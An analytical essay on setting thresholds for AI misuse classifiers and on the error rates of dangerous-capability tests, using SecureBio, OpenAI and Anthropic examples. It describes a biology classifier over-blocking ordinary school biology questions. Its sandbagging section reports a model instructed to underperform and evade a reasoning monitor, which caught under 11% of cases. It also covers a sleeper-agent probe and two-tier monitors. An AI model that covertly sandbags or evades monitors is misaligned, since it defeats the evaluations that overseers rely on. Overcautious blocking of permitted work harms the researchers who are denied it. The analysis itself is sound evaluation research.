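> The plot shows how many biology requests GPT-6 Astra would be expected to refuse at different prevalences of dangerous requests. SecureBio tested the model with its safeguards active before its release on September 3, 2026, using 398 prompts that a model should refuse for general users and 144 benign prompts, many of them borderline. The system refused 82.9% of the prompts it should refuse (95% interval 79% to 86%) and 4.7% of the benign ones (2.3% to 9.5%). The shaded prevalence range, 0.1% to 1%, is an assumption. At 0.1%,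 a million requests would include 1,000 dangerous ones. The system would refuse 829 of these, answer 171, and refuse about 47,000 harmless requests (23,000 to 95,000), so about 1.7% of its refusals would be correct. The curves apply to single requests that resemble the benchmark. False refusals are probably much rarer on ordinary traffic. The test did not include jailbreaks, and the results may change when OpenAI updates its safeguards.

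## Choosing a threshold when misses and false alarms cost differently

The best balance between misses and false alarms depends on how many times worse a missed dangerous request is than a false alarm. An operator who can estimate this ratio, even roughly, can combine it with the prevalence of dangerous requests to choose a point on the detector's ROC curve.

### The slope rule

Let *p* be the prevalence, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, as before. Let M be the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm, each measured against the correct decision in the same case. The average cost per case is

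M × p × (1 − D) + A × (1 − p) × F

Suppose the operator lowers the threshold slightly, so that D rises by ΔD and F by ΔF. The extra detections save M × p × ΔD, and the extra false alarms cost A × (1 − p) × ΔF. The change is worthwhile if

ΔD / ΔF > ((1 − p) / p) × (A / M)

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve. Most curves are steep at the left, where a few more false alarms add many detections, and flatten towards the right. The operator should therefore keep lowering the threshold until the slope falls to the value on the right-hand side. *CAD optimal operating point*, a textbook chapter on software for radiologists, credits this rule to a 1978 paper by C. E. Metz. Doctors still use it, for example to choose cut-offs for a liver test in *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C*.

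The US National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives an example in which detecting a disease early adds half a year of life and a false positive takes away 0.05 years, so a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% of people have the disease, there are nine healthy people for each patient, and the best threshold is where the slope of the ROC curve is 9 × 0.1, or 0.9. On the example's curve, that point has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 17%. If only 1% have the disease and the harms stay the same, there are 99 healthy people for each patient, so the best slope rises to 9.9 and the two rates fall to 42% and 1%.

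The cost ratio has an equally large effect. The table uses the detector from the section on AUC, which has an AUC of 0.95 and equally spread scores, and assumes that one request in 1,000 is dangerous.

| One miss costs as much as | Best slope | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 100 | 0.08% | 21% |
| 100 false alarms | 10 | 1.6% | 57% |
| 1,000 false alarms | 1 | 12% | 88% |
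| 10,000 false alarms | 0.1 | 43% | 98% |

If dangerous requests were ten times rarer, a miss would have to be about ten times as costly to justify the same threshold.

Researchers often avoid the question of costs by choosing the threshold with the largest difference between D and F, a measure called Youden's index. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this choice implicitly sets M / A equal to (1 − p) / p, so a miss counts as much as 99 false alarms at a prevalence of 1% and as much as 9,999 at 0.01%. Smits finds this hard to defend, because a doctor would have to treat a missed lung cancer as less serious in men than in women just because more men have the disease. An AI developer might believe that a miss is as bad as 9,999 false alarms, but should reach that figure by considering the harms.

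### A break-even between two operating points

Evaluators often have only a few measured operating points instead of a whole curve. They can still apply the rule to the straight line between two points. In SecureBio's test, GPT-5.6 Sol had a detection rate of 66.2% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and GPT-6 Astra had 82.9% and 4.7%. The slope between them is 16.7 / 3.7, or about 4.5. Astra's operating point is better if

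M / A > ((1 − p) / p) × (3.7 / 16.7)

If 0.01% of requests are dangerous, Astra is better only if a miss is more than about 2,200 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% are dangerous, the figure is about 22. So two people who agree about the harms could still prefer different models if they disagree about how common dangerous requests are.

These break-even values are approximate. The gap of 3.7 percentage points corresponds to about five of SecureBio's 144 benign prompts. If only 5% of harmless requests in ordinary use were as difficult as these prompts, and neither model refused any of the others, the break-even at 0.01% would fall from 2,200 to about 110.

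### Net benefit and decision curves

Clinical researchers have a standard way to compare several operating points at once. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define the net benefit of a test, which in the notation used here is

net benefit = D × p − F × (1 − p) × (A / M)

The first term is the rate of correct alarms. The second converts false alarms into the same unit so that they can be subtracted. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to catching seven cases per 100 people with no false alarms.

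Doctors usually express the relative harm of misses and false alarms as a threshold probability, the lowest risk at which they would act. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies for each useful one, so they act when the risk is at least 10%. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives the general formula for the threshold probability, A / (A + M), where A is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. An AI developer who thinks a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms should therefore block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. That figure is also the right threshold for a detector's score if the scores are accurate probabilities. Many detectors' scores are not, so their operators have to find the threshold from measured error rates.

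A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. It also includes lines for acting on everyone and acting on no one, since a test is useful only if it beats both. The table gives four points from such a plot for Sol and Astra, at a prevalence of 0.01%, or 100 dangerous requests per million. Net benefit is in correct refusals per million requests.

| One miss costs as much as | Threshold probability | Refuse nothing | Sol | Astra | Refuse everything |
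|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 1% | **0** | −34 | −387 | −9,899 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.1% | 0 | **56** | 36 | −900 |
| 10,000 false alarms | 0.01% | 0 | 65 | **78** | 0 |
| 100,000 false alarms | 0.001% | 0 | 66 | 82 | **90** |

A different option is best in each row. Sol's operating point is best if a miss is as bad as about 150 to 2,200 false alarms, and Astra's is best from about 2,200 to about 56,000. Below about 150, it would be better to have no safeguard, and above about 56,000, it would be better to refuse every biology request.

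The AUC can't settle which model is better when misses and false alarms cost differently. *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 3. The ROC plot* (Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues, 2020) compares two simulated models, with AUCs of 0.78 and 0.82, that predict whether tumour tissue remains after chemotherapy. For doctors who would operate at a risk of 20% or more, the model with the lower AUC has the higher net benefit. It catches 96.7% of the remaining tumours, against 97.0% for the other model, but spares 26.4% of patients without a tumour an unnecessary operation, against 19.1%. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes a more general objection. If one classifier performs better below some cost ratio and the other above it, and the true ratio is known to lie on one side, an average over all ratios is worthless.

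*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) recommends reporting results at several thresholds, because the harm from misses and false alarms varies between users of the same test. Its example is the ovarian tumour model discussed earlier. The paper estimates that treating a cancer prevents death or severe illness in 80 of 100 patients, and that unnecessary surgery seriously harms 5 of 100. Detecting one cancer is then worth 16 unnecessary operations, and the threshold should be 5 / (5 + 80), or 6%. At that threshold, the model catches 98% of cancers and correctly clears 61% of benign tumours. A threshold of 31% gives the fewest errors overall, but the model then catches only 88% of cancers.

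Doctors in other countries might reasonably use different estimates. When Van Calster and colleagues asked clinicians from several countries about the same model, the thresholds they considered acceptable ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer found, while a 40% threshold means accepting only 1.5.

People probably disagree even more about AI misuse, because nobody has good data on how often a missed request leads to harm. A developer could publish the detection rate and false-positive rate at three or four thresholds, including the one in use. A hospital, a university and a government institute could then each calculate the net benefit using their own weighting of misses against false alarms. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking people for the largest number of false positives they would tolerate to find one true case. Most people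 would probably find that easier to answer than how bad a miss is.

### The Claude Fable 5 biology classifier

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put nearly all the weight on avoiding misses. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that most requests about biology or chemistry would go to a weaker model, then Claude Opus 4.8. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research and its models had become better at practical science.

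One of its tests concerned the outer shell of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The new models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell's assembly better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

In August, Anthropic explained that it had knowingly accepted many false positives because misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. This strongly supports the decision to launch, since biologists were hardly worse off with the broad classifier than with a delay, and everyone else got the new model sooner. It is a weaker reason to keep the classifier broad afterwards, when the realistic alternative is a narrower one.

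Anthropic's launch figures give little idea of the burden on biologists. It reported that its safeguards, including those for cybersecurity, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so a classifier could block every biology question and still meet that figure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects results from named outside testers:

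- Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.
- The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, found that it refused about 35% of the tasks.
- Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its general index went to the weaker model, most of them science questions.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test with 120 exam questions. The classifier blocked all 15 questions from high-school biology but only 11 of 15 from virology. This is weak evidence, because the test was small and the report is unsigned, but it agrees with the result from Vals AI and with users' experience. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

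In Anthropic's testing, the August update reduced switches to the weaker model after biology-related requests by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* instead describes the result as 85% fewer alarms on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The first description covers all biology alarms, including correct ones, while the second covers only one kind of false alarm. Both can be true if harmless elementary questions caused most of the alarms, but only the second describes the false-positive rate.

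The effect on users also depends on the product. According to the website Noqta (2026), switches to a weaker model for any reason fell by 67% in the Claude.ai chatbot but by only 17% in Claude Code, a programming tool. If biology alarms fell by 85% in both, they had caused about 80% of switches in the chatbot and 20% in the programming tool.

Anthropic's August post does not give the classifier's detection rate before or after the update, and whether the update was worthwhile depends heavily on those rates. Suppose that 100 of a million biology requests are dangerous, and that the old classifier flagged 90% of the harmless ones and caught 99 of the dangerous ones. An 85% reduction in false alarms would spare about 765,000 harmless requests. If the new classifier catches 95 dangerous requests, the update is worthwhile unless a miss does more harm than about 190,000 false alarms. If it catches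 80, the break-even falls to about 40,000.

The update may also have lost no detections. Anthropic's diagram shows a boundary that moved towards allowing more, and the company says the classifier also became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. Without the detection rates before and after the update, readers can't tell how much of the 85% came from better classification and how much from accepting more risk. SecureBio's tracking of Claude Opus 5.5 is more informative because it covers both benign and dangerous prompts.

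Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but gives no numbers. Fable still sends a large share of questions about virology, toxicology and drug design to Opus. These alarms are intended, so the ranking probably doesn't count them as false positives.

### The argument from catastrophic harm

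Some harms are so large that almost any number of false alarms might seem acceptable. Suppose a biological attack would kill a million people, and one missed request in a million leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Each miss then causes one death on average. If a false alarm wastes ten minutes of a user's time and a death takes away 40 years of life, a miss is as bad as about two million false alarms. That is far above 56,000, the ratio at which refusing everything became the best option in the example above.

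The weak point of this argument is its assumption that one in a million missed requests leads to an attack, a rate nobody can measure. If the rate were one in a billion, a miss would be as bad as about 2,100 false alarms, and Sol's more permissive operating point would be slightly better than Astra's. The rate must also exclude attackers who would get the same answer from another model. Estimates of it could easily span a factor of 1,000, which is enough to justify almost any threshold.

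False alarms can also lead to deaths. Anthropic reports that its protein designers completed parts of the drug design process about ten times faster with Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer safeguards. If one false alarm in a billion delayed a treatment long enough for 1,000 people to die, the expected loss per false alarm would be about three times the ten minutes assumed above. The argument still holds, because a pandemic could kill far more people than a delayed drug. But if we multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms for misses, we have to do the same for false alarms.

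Even when misses do much more harm than false alarms, extra false alarms are also justified only if they bring extra detections. One of the blocked questions in the unsigned report was about natural selection in giraffes, and blocking it protects nobody. Anthropic's best reply is that skilled attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, so a classifier that can't yet tell the two apart has to block some ordinary research too. That argument supports a safety margin around virology and toxicology, but not blocking school biology for longer than it takes to train a better classifier.

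If people review the alarms, too many false ones can make the whole system catch fewer dangerous cases. Hospital staff call this alert fatigue. A doctor who sees dozens of irrelevant drug warnings a day may start dismissing warnings without reading them, including important ones. Reviewers of AI alarms could plausibly do the same.

A small drop in reviewers' accuracy could cancel the benefit of a looser threshold. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe has a detection rate of 89.5% at a false-positive rate of 1% and 96.8% at 5%. If one prompt in 1,000 is a trigger, about one alarm in 12 would be real at the stricter threshold and one in 53 at the looser one, which would produce nearly five times as many alarms. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of the real cases they see at the stricter threshold, so that the system catches 85% overall. If they recognised less than 88% at the looser threshold, the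 system would catch fewer cases than it did at the stricter one.

An operator can measure alert fatigue by adding known dangerous cases to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they recognise at different volumes of alarms. The operator would then need to apply the slope rule to the combined detection rate of the detector and its reviewers. Alert fatigue is not a problem for Fable 5's biology classifier, because its alarms switch the model automatically.

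### Better detectors and verified access

A better detector eases the trade-off, because it can catch as many dangerous requests with fewer false alarms. A reported reduction in false alarms may have other causes, though. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because it changed its policy and now allows the model to search for software vulnerabilities.

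Verified access lets a developer set different thresholds for different users. Suppose that one biology request in 1,000 is dangerous among ordinary users, but only one in 100,000 among scientists whose identity and employer the developer has checked. If misses and false alarms did the same harm in both groups, the best slope would be about 100 times as steep for the scientists, and the detector should raise far fewer alarms on their requests. A false alarm probably harms a working scientist more than a curious student, which is another reason to be lenient. But a trained biologist could do more damage with a dangerous answer, and attackers would have a strong reason to steal a verified account.

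Once most professional researchers have separate access through the verification programme, there is more reason to set a stricter threshold for unverified users, because false alarms on them do less damage to science and dangerous requests make up a larger share of their traffic. But if the programme admits researchers slowly and the developer tightens the threshold too soon, researchers still waiting could be worse off than before.

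Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research. When the model was released, only a set of US organisations had access, so the programme had not yet reduced the harm of false alarms for biologists elsewhere. Anthropic also uses less formal evidence about users. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company considers "a range of account trust signals" to reduce false positives.

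### The cost of each response

The same false alarm can barely affect a user or make them lose a whole day's work, depending on how the system responds. Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers had flagged, the combined system scored 93.18% and ranked second. The score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place, when Vals AI counted every flagged question as a failure. The flagged questions were the same in both cases, so switching to the weaker model prevented most of the drop in score on this test.

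False alarms probably do more harm on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had switched to Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, so the weaker model may explain only part of the gap. In Claude's apps, the conversation stays with Opus after a switch unless the user changes it back, so one false alarm can affect many later answers. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. API developers get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

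A weaker response also prevents less harm. Opus can still give a malicious user some help, though less than Fable would, while blocking the request gives none. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning instead of passing them to another model. In the slope rule, M must therefore be the harm the particular response prevents, and A the inconvenience it causes.

A false alarm that only starts a second check does much less harm than any of these. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes this kind of setup for cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model examines whatever the probe flags. OpenAI's two-tier misuse monitor works similarly.

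The first stage can therefore run at a much lower threshold than a detector that blocks requests directly. In the table of slopes above, if one miss is as bad as 100 wrongly blocked requests, the best threshold for a detector that blocks directly catches 57% of dangerous requests. If a second check is only a hundredth as bad as a wrong block, a miss is as bad as 10,000 second checks. The best first stage would then catch 98% of dangerous requests and send 43% of harmless ones to the second model. This assumes that the second model makes no mistakes. In practice it would miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones, so the best first-stage threshold would be somewhat higher.

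An operator can also set several thresholds on one detector, so that moderately suspicious requests get a second check, more suspicious ones go to a weaker model, and the highest-scoring ones are blocked. If a developer then adds all the alarms together, many harmless second checks can make the system look much more disruptive than it is, or hide a small number of wrong blocks that cause most of the harm.

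## Testing whether a model has a dangerous capability

A capability test can miss a dangerous capability that a model has, or seem to find one that it lacks. Developers publish scores and verdicts but not how often such tests are wrong. Nobody has the data to calculate either an AUC or the error rates at the threshold, which an AUC would hide.

### From a score to a verdict

Developers rely on several kinds of evidence. They often compare a model's pass rate on a benchmark with the scores of human experts. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and evaluators compare the two groups' results. In expert red teaming, specialists use the model to plan an attack and then rate how useful it was.

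OpenAI uses indicative thresholds to interpret benchmark scores. A score above a threshold is evidence, but not proof, that the model has reached a certain level of danger. For "High" capability in biology, OpenAI derived the thresholds from human experts.

| Test | Basis of the threshold | Threshold | Astra's score | Astra's score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
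| Published laboratory protocols | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | Most common expert answer to each question | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Some of these thresholds are imprecise. Among 12 scientists, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so testing 12 different scientists could easily have moved the threshold by several points.

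On the test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, which is below the threshold. OpenAI counts refusals as correct so that safety training can't make a model look less capable. This raises the score to 54, which is above the threshold, as the last column shows.

For the more dangerous "Critical" level in biology, OpenAI had no comparable expert scores. It set the thresholds for three new tests mainly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls them preliminary. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current Critical tests.

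Astra also fell below a threshold for AI self-improvement, a category that covers a model's ability to do AI research. OpenAI tested it on 41 bugs that had come up in the company's research experiments and had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which OpenAI puts below its indicative threshold for High. With so few bugs, Astra's true success rate on similar ones could be from about 63% to 88%. The test therefore couldn't reliably separate a model just below a threshold of, say, 80% from one just above it.

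Cybersecurity tests can give more direct evidence, because an evaluator can run an attack and see whether it works. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. In one test, experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. If the experts had stopped after the first success, they would have credited Astra with an ability it had not yet shown.

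Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Its tests ran without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. If OpenAI's rating is right, a developer who relied only on Irregular's result might have missed the capability.

Anthropic relies more on judgement for CB-2, its threshold for a model that can replace the rare experts needed to make a novel chemical or biological weapon. In November 2026, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence from the system card. The 32 participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either rare earths or bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 27 said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated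 that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what higher number would have led to the opposite decision. This is a serious gap, because nobody can work out how often a developer's rule would be wrong unless the developer specifies the result that would change its verdict.

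### Error rates that nobody has measured

For a capability test, sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of harmless models that score below it. Estimating either one, or an AUC, would require many models whose true capabilities are already known. No such collection exists, and building one for biological weapons would mean letting people try to make the weapons. The available models are also closely related. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, for example, probably share many strengths and weaknesses, so testing both would provide less evidence than testing two independent models.

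Developers are unlikely to have enough dangerous models to support even a modest guarantee about a test's sensitivity. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 90%, an evaluator would have to test 29 independent dangerous models and catch all of them. If the evaluator tested only five and caught them all, the true sensitivity could still be as low as 55% at the same confidence level.

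OpenAI set three of the four thresholds above at about the 80th percentile of experts, so roughly four in five of those experts would score below them. Many of these people could surely give a novice meaningful help with a known virus. If so, a test with such a threshold would miss most of the people who have the ability it is meant to detect.

However, a model may outscore a virologist on a written test and still be worse at guiding someone through an experiment. Uplift trials with real laboratory work would help show whether written tests more often overstate or understate models' ability to do this.

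A confidence interval around a score shows how much the score might change with another set of similar tasks. It doesn't show whether the model has the dangerous capability, because a model could solve every such task and still be unable to help with a weapon.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, explore the problem with a mathematical model. They place all dangers on a single scale from 0 to 10 and give a set of tests a detection rate at each level. The chance of never noticing that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold is

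C = exp(−total detection rate between the threshold and the top of the scale)

Suppose the threshold is at level 5. If the detection rate is a constant 0.5 per level, the total is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is about 8%. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built tests for the worst dangers, the total falls to 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to about 41%. If the threshold itself is well inside the poorly tested range, the chance of a miss exceeds 80%.

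These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues warn that inferring the detection rates of real tests is difficult. They also assume that tests never give false positives, so their model can't estimate how often a developer would restrict a harmless system. The model implies that developers need good tests above the danger threshold as well as around it, because harder tests could still catch a system that the tests near the threshold miss.

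### What a reassuring result leaves open

For a single model, the equivalent of prevalence is the prior probability, which is the evaluator's estimate, before seeing the test result, of how likely the model is to have the capability. The evaluator might base this estimate on the previous model's results and on how much the new model has improved at related tasks.

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Both figures are assumptions. If the model scores below the threshold, Bayes' rule gives

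remaining probability = (1 − sensitivity) × prior / [(1 − sensitivity) × prior + specificity × (1 − prior)]

| Prior probability that the model is dangerous | After a score below the threshold | After a score above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 33% |
| 50% | 11% | 82% |
| 90% | 53% | 98% |

If 50 of 100 models are dangerous, as in the middle row, 5 of the dangerous models and 40 of the harmless ones would pass the test. So 5 of the 45 models that pass (11%) would be dangerous. In the last row, a model that passes the same test is still more likely than not to be dangerous.

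In every row, a reassuring result divides the odds that the model is dangerous by eight, and an alarming one multiplies them by 4.5. Two people with different priors can therefore agree about how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether to release the model.

Repeated tests add less evidence than this calculation might suggest. Two independent reassuring results would reduce a prior of 50% to about 1.5%. But if the second test has the same blind spots as the first, the probability could stay at the 11% reached after the first test. Shared blind spots also limit the evidence from giving the same tests to successive models, and each new model may have abilities that the previous one lacked.

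### Deliberate underperformance and weak elicitation

Sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, lowers the test's sensitivity. If half of dangerous models did this without being detected, a sensitivity of 90% would fall to 45%. The next table shows how this would change the probability that a model is dangerous despite a reassuring result, with specificity still at 80%.

| Sensitivity | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
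|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4% | 11% | 53% |
| 45% | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

In the last row, the test is worthless because dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to score above the threshold. Sensitivity may also be lowest for the most capable models, which matter most, if they are the best at hiding what they can do.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. An equal drop on the unpublished-protocols test would take its unadjusted score from 48% to about 33%, below the threshold. On the virology test, an equal drop would still leave Astra well above the threshold.

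When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and evade detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning recognised the underperformance on fewer than 11% of the affected WMDP questions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was nearly 100%. On a set of coding tasks, the same monitor caught none of Astra's underperformance. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. These experiments tested what Astra can do when instructed, so they are not evidence that it underperforms on its own initiative.

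Poor testing can lower sensitivity just as much as deception can. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance, for example by giving it better instructions, more computing time or suitable tools. OpenAI describes its capability scores as a lower bound because better elicitation could raise them.

One of Anthropic's tests, which compares Claude with 57 people on a task that involves modelling and designing RNA sequences, may give the model too few resources. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimates that the people received two to ten times as many resources as the model. They were told to spend up to three hours on the task, while the model's allowance of a million tokens would cost about $50. The estimate is rough, but Anthropic could check whether the allowance is too small by running the test again with a larger one and publishing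 both scores.

In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for treating the model's bad habits as reassuring. Opus 5 failed some experiments because it spent too long checking its own work, in one case idling for eight hours of a 24-hour study. Mowshowitz argues that "what matters is what a smart user can elicit", and a smart user would have stepped in. That standard is right for a well-resourced attacker, but the unaided result may be more realistic for a novice who couldn't recognise the problem. How much help testers should give the model therefore depends on the threat.

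Models can also score lower because they are honest. Anthropic examined 18 transcripts in which Opus 5 might have been sandbagging. In 16 of them, according to Mowshowitz, the model had found a way to score higher but didn't use it because that would have been gaming the test. A developer who treated every low score of this kind as deception would get many false alarms, but ignoring these scores could lead the developer to underestimate the model.

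### Safeguards without proof

Developers often apply safeguards because they can't rule a capability out. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and thinks laboratory uplift studies might change this conclusion. Anthropic takes the same approach at CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, because it finds it hard to be fully confident whether a model has crossed that threshold.

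Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It still restricted dual-use biology in the public version. It later applied the same expanded safeguards to Opus 5.5, which it also placed below CB-2.

Classifying models this way is like lowering a detector's threshold, except that each false positive means a harmless model is restricted unnecessarily. The rule for combining several tests has a similar effect. Suppose a developer runs four independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

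| Treat the model as dangerous if it exceeds the threshold on | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| at least one test | 99.99% | 59% |
| at least two tests | 99.6% | 18% |
| at least three tests | 95% | 3% |
| all four tests | 66% | 0.2% |

Real tests aren't independent, so the differences would be smaller. But the table shows that Astra's result on the High biology tests, three out of four, could be strong or weak evidence depending on a rule that the developer should choose in advance. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests because scores may have become too high to distinguish between models. Astra exceeded the threshold on both, so without them the same model would be above the threshold on one test of two.

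When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it also took the precaution of recording the best score from any version of the model saved during training, even if the final version did worse. This raises sensitivity but gives a harmless model more chances to exceed a threshold by luck.

The case for precaution depends on how harmful a miss would be. Under the rule for weighing misses against false alarms, a remaining 11% probability that the model is dangerous justifies safeguards if failing to protect a dangerous model would do more than eight times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. At 1.4%, the harm would have to be more than 72 times as great. For biological weapons, even the higher ratio is easy to defend if the safeguards are narrow. A developer can also loosen safeguards later, as Anthropic did in August, but it can't take back dangerous help its model has already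 given.

*Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) gives an example of the drawback of precaution. Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program for analysing gene activity, and asked Fable to help rewrite it in another programming language. Fable's safeguards immediately flagged the request and gave the option of sending it to Opus 4.8. This is a better argument against the breadth of the classifier than against precaution, because Anthropic could have classified the model as dangerous and still let through a request to translate code.

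A more fundamental objection is that precaution can make the tests irrelevant. If a developer applies safeguards whenever it can't rule out a capability, and its tests can no longer rule anything out, the results stop affecting the decision. Anthropic came close to this with Opus 4.6. Low benchmark scores would have let the company easily rule out that the model had reached its next threshold for automated AI research, but the model's scores were roughly at the cutoff. Scores above the cutoff would not show that the model had reached the threshold, only that it might have. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on general impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

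Mowshowitz complains that the autonomy tests for Opus 5 are saturated too, and that Anthropic decides on "vibes". Expert judgement can be better evidence than a saturated benchmark, but its error rates are even harder to estimate. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 agrees that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2, but objects that the verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts and that no independent organisation has checked it. The chemistry panel had only three experts. Two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero out of four. Replacing one person on a panel this small could change the result.

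Judgement is also difficult when the evidence is close to the threshold. One of Anthropic's criteria for dangerous AI research ability is that AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own AI progress. Shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR, which tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the threshold did not apply, and Mowshowitz disagrees. METR may not have measured exactly what Anthropic's criterion requires, but an estimate with this range can't show that the true figure is below 2.

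*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping thresholds such as CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels below them. Developers already introduce safeguards between the official thresholds, and warning levels would make this practice more transparent. Each level could have a proportionate response, such as closer monitoring at the lowest level and verified access at a higher one. The developer would still need to define the levels before seeing the results.

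Changing a threshold after a test can also change the verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. Such updates can be justified, but Bova and colleagues warn that developers under deadline pressure may dismiss early warnings as false positives. A developer could publish the verdicts its previous models would have received under the new threshold, which would reduce suspicion that it made the change to dismiss a warning.

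### Plotting the result against the prior

An evaluator could plot the prior-probability example, with the prior on the horizontal axis and the probability after the test on the vertical axis. One curve would be for a reassuring result and another for an alarming one. Readers could then use their own priors instead of accepting the developer's.

A single curve showing how likely a model is to have a dangerous capability after a reassuring test result would look much more precise than the evidence behind it. On a prevalence plot for a detector, the error rates come from measurements, and a random sample of traffic can narrow the range of prevalences. For a capability test, the sensitivity, specificity and prior probability are all guesses. If sensitivity and specificity could each be anywhere from 60% to 95%, a reassuring result would reduce a prior of 50% to somewhere between 5% and 40%.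 If the prior could also be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the probability after that result could be anywhere from 0.6% to 86%.

The plot is still useful for checking a developer's argument that a passing model is safe. The argument assumes either that the model was unlikely to be dangerous before the test or that the test rarely misses dangerous models. The second assumption can be checked by working backwards from the desired probability of danger after a pass to the sensitivity the test would need. For a pass to lower that probability from 50% to 5%, a test with a specificity of 80% needs a sensitivity of about 96%. Demonstrating that sensitivity with 95% confidence would require testing at least 70 independent dangerous models and missing none.

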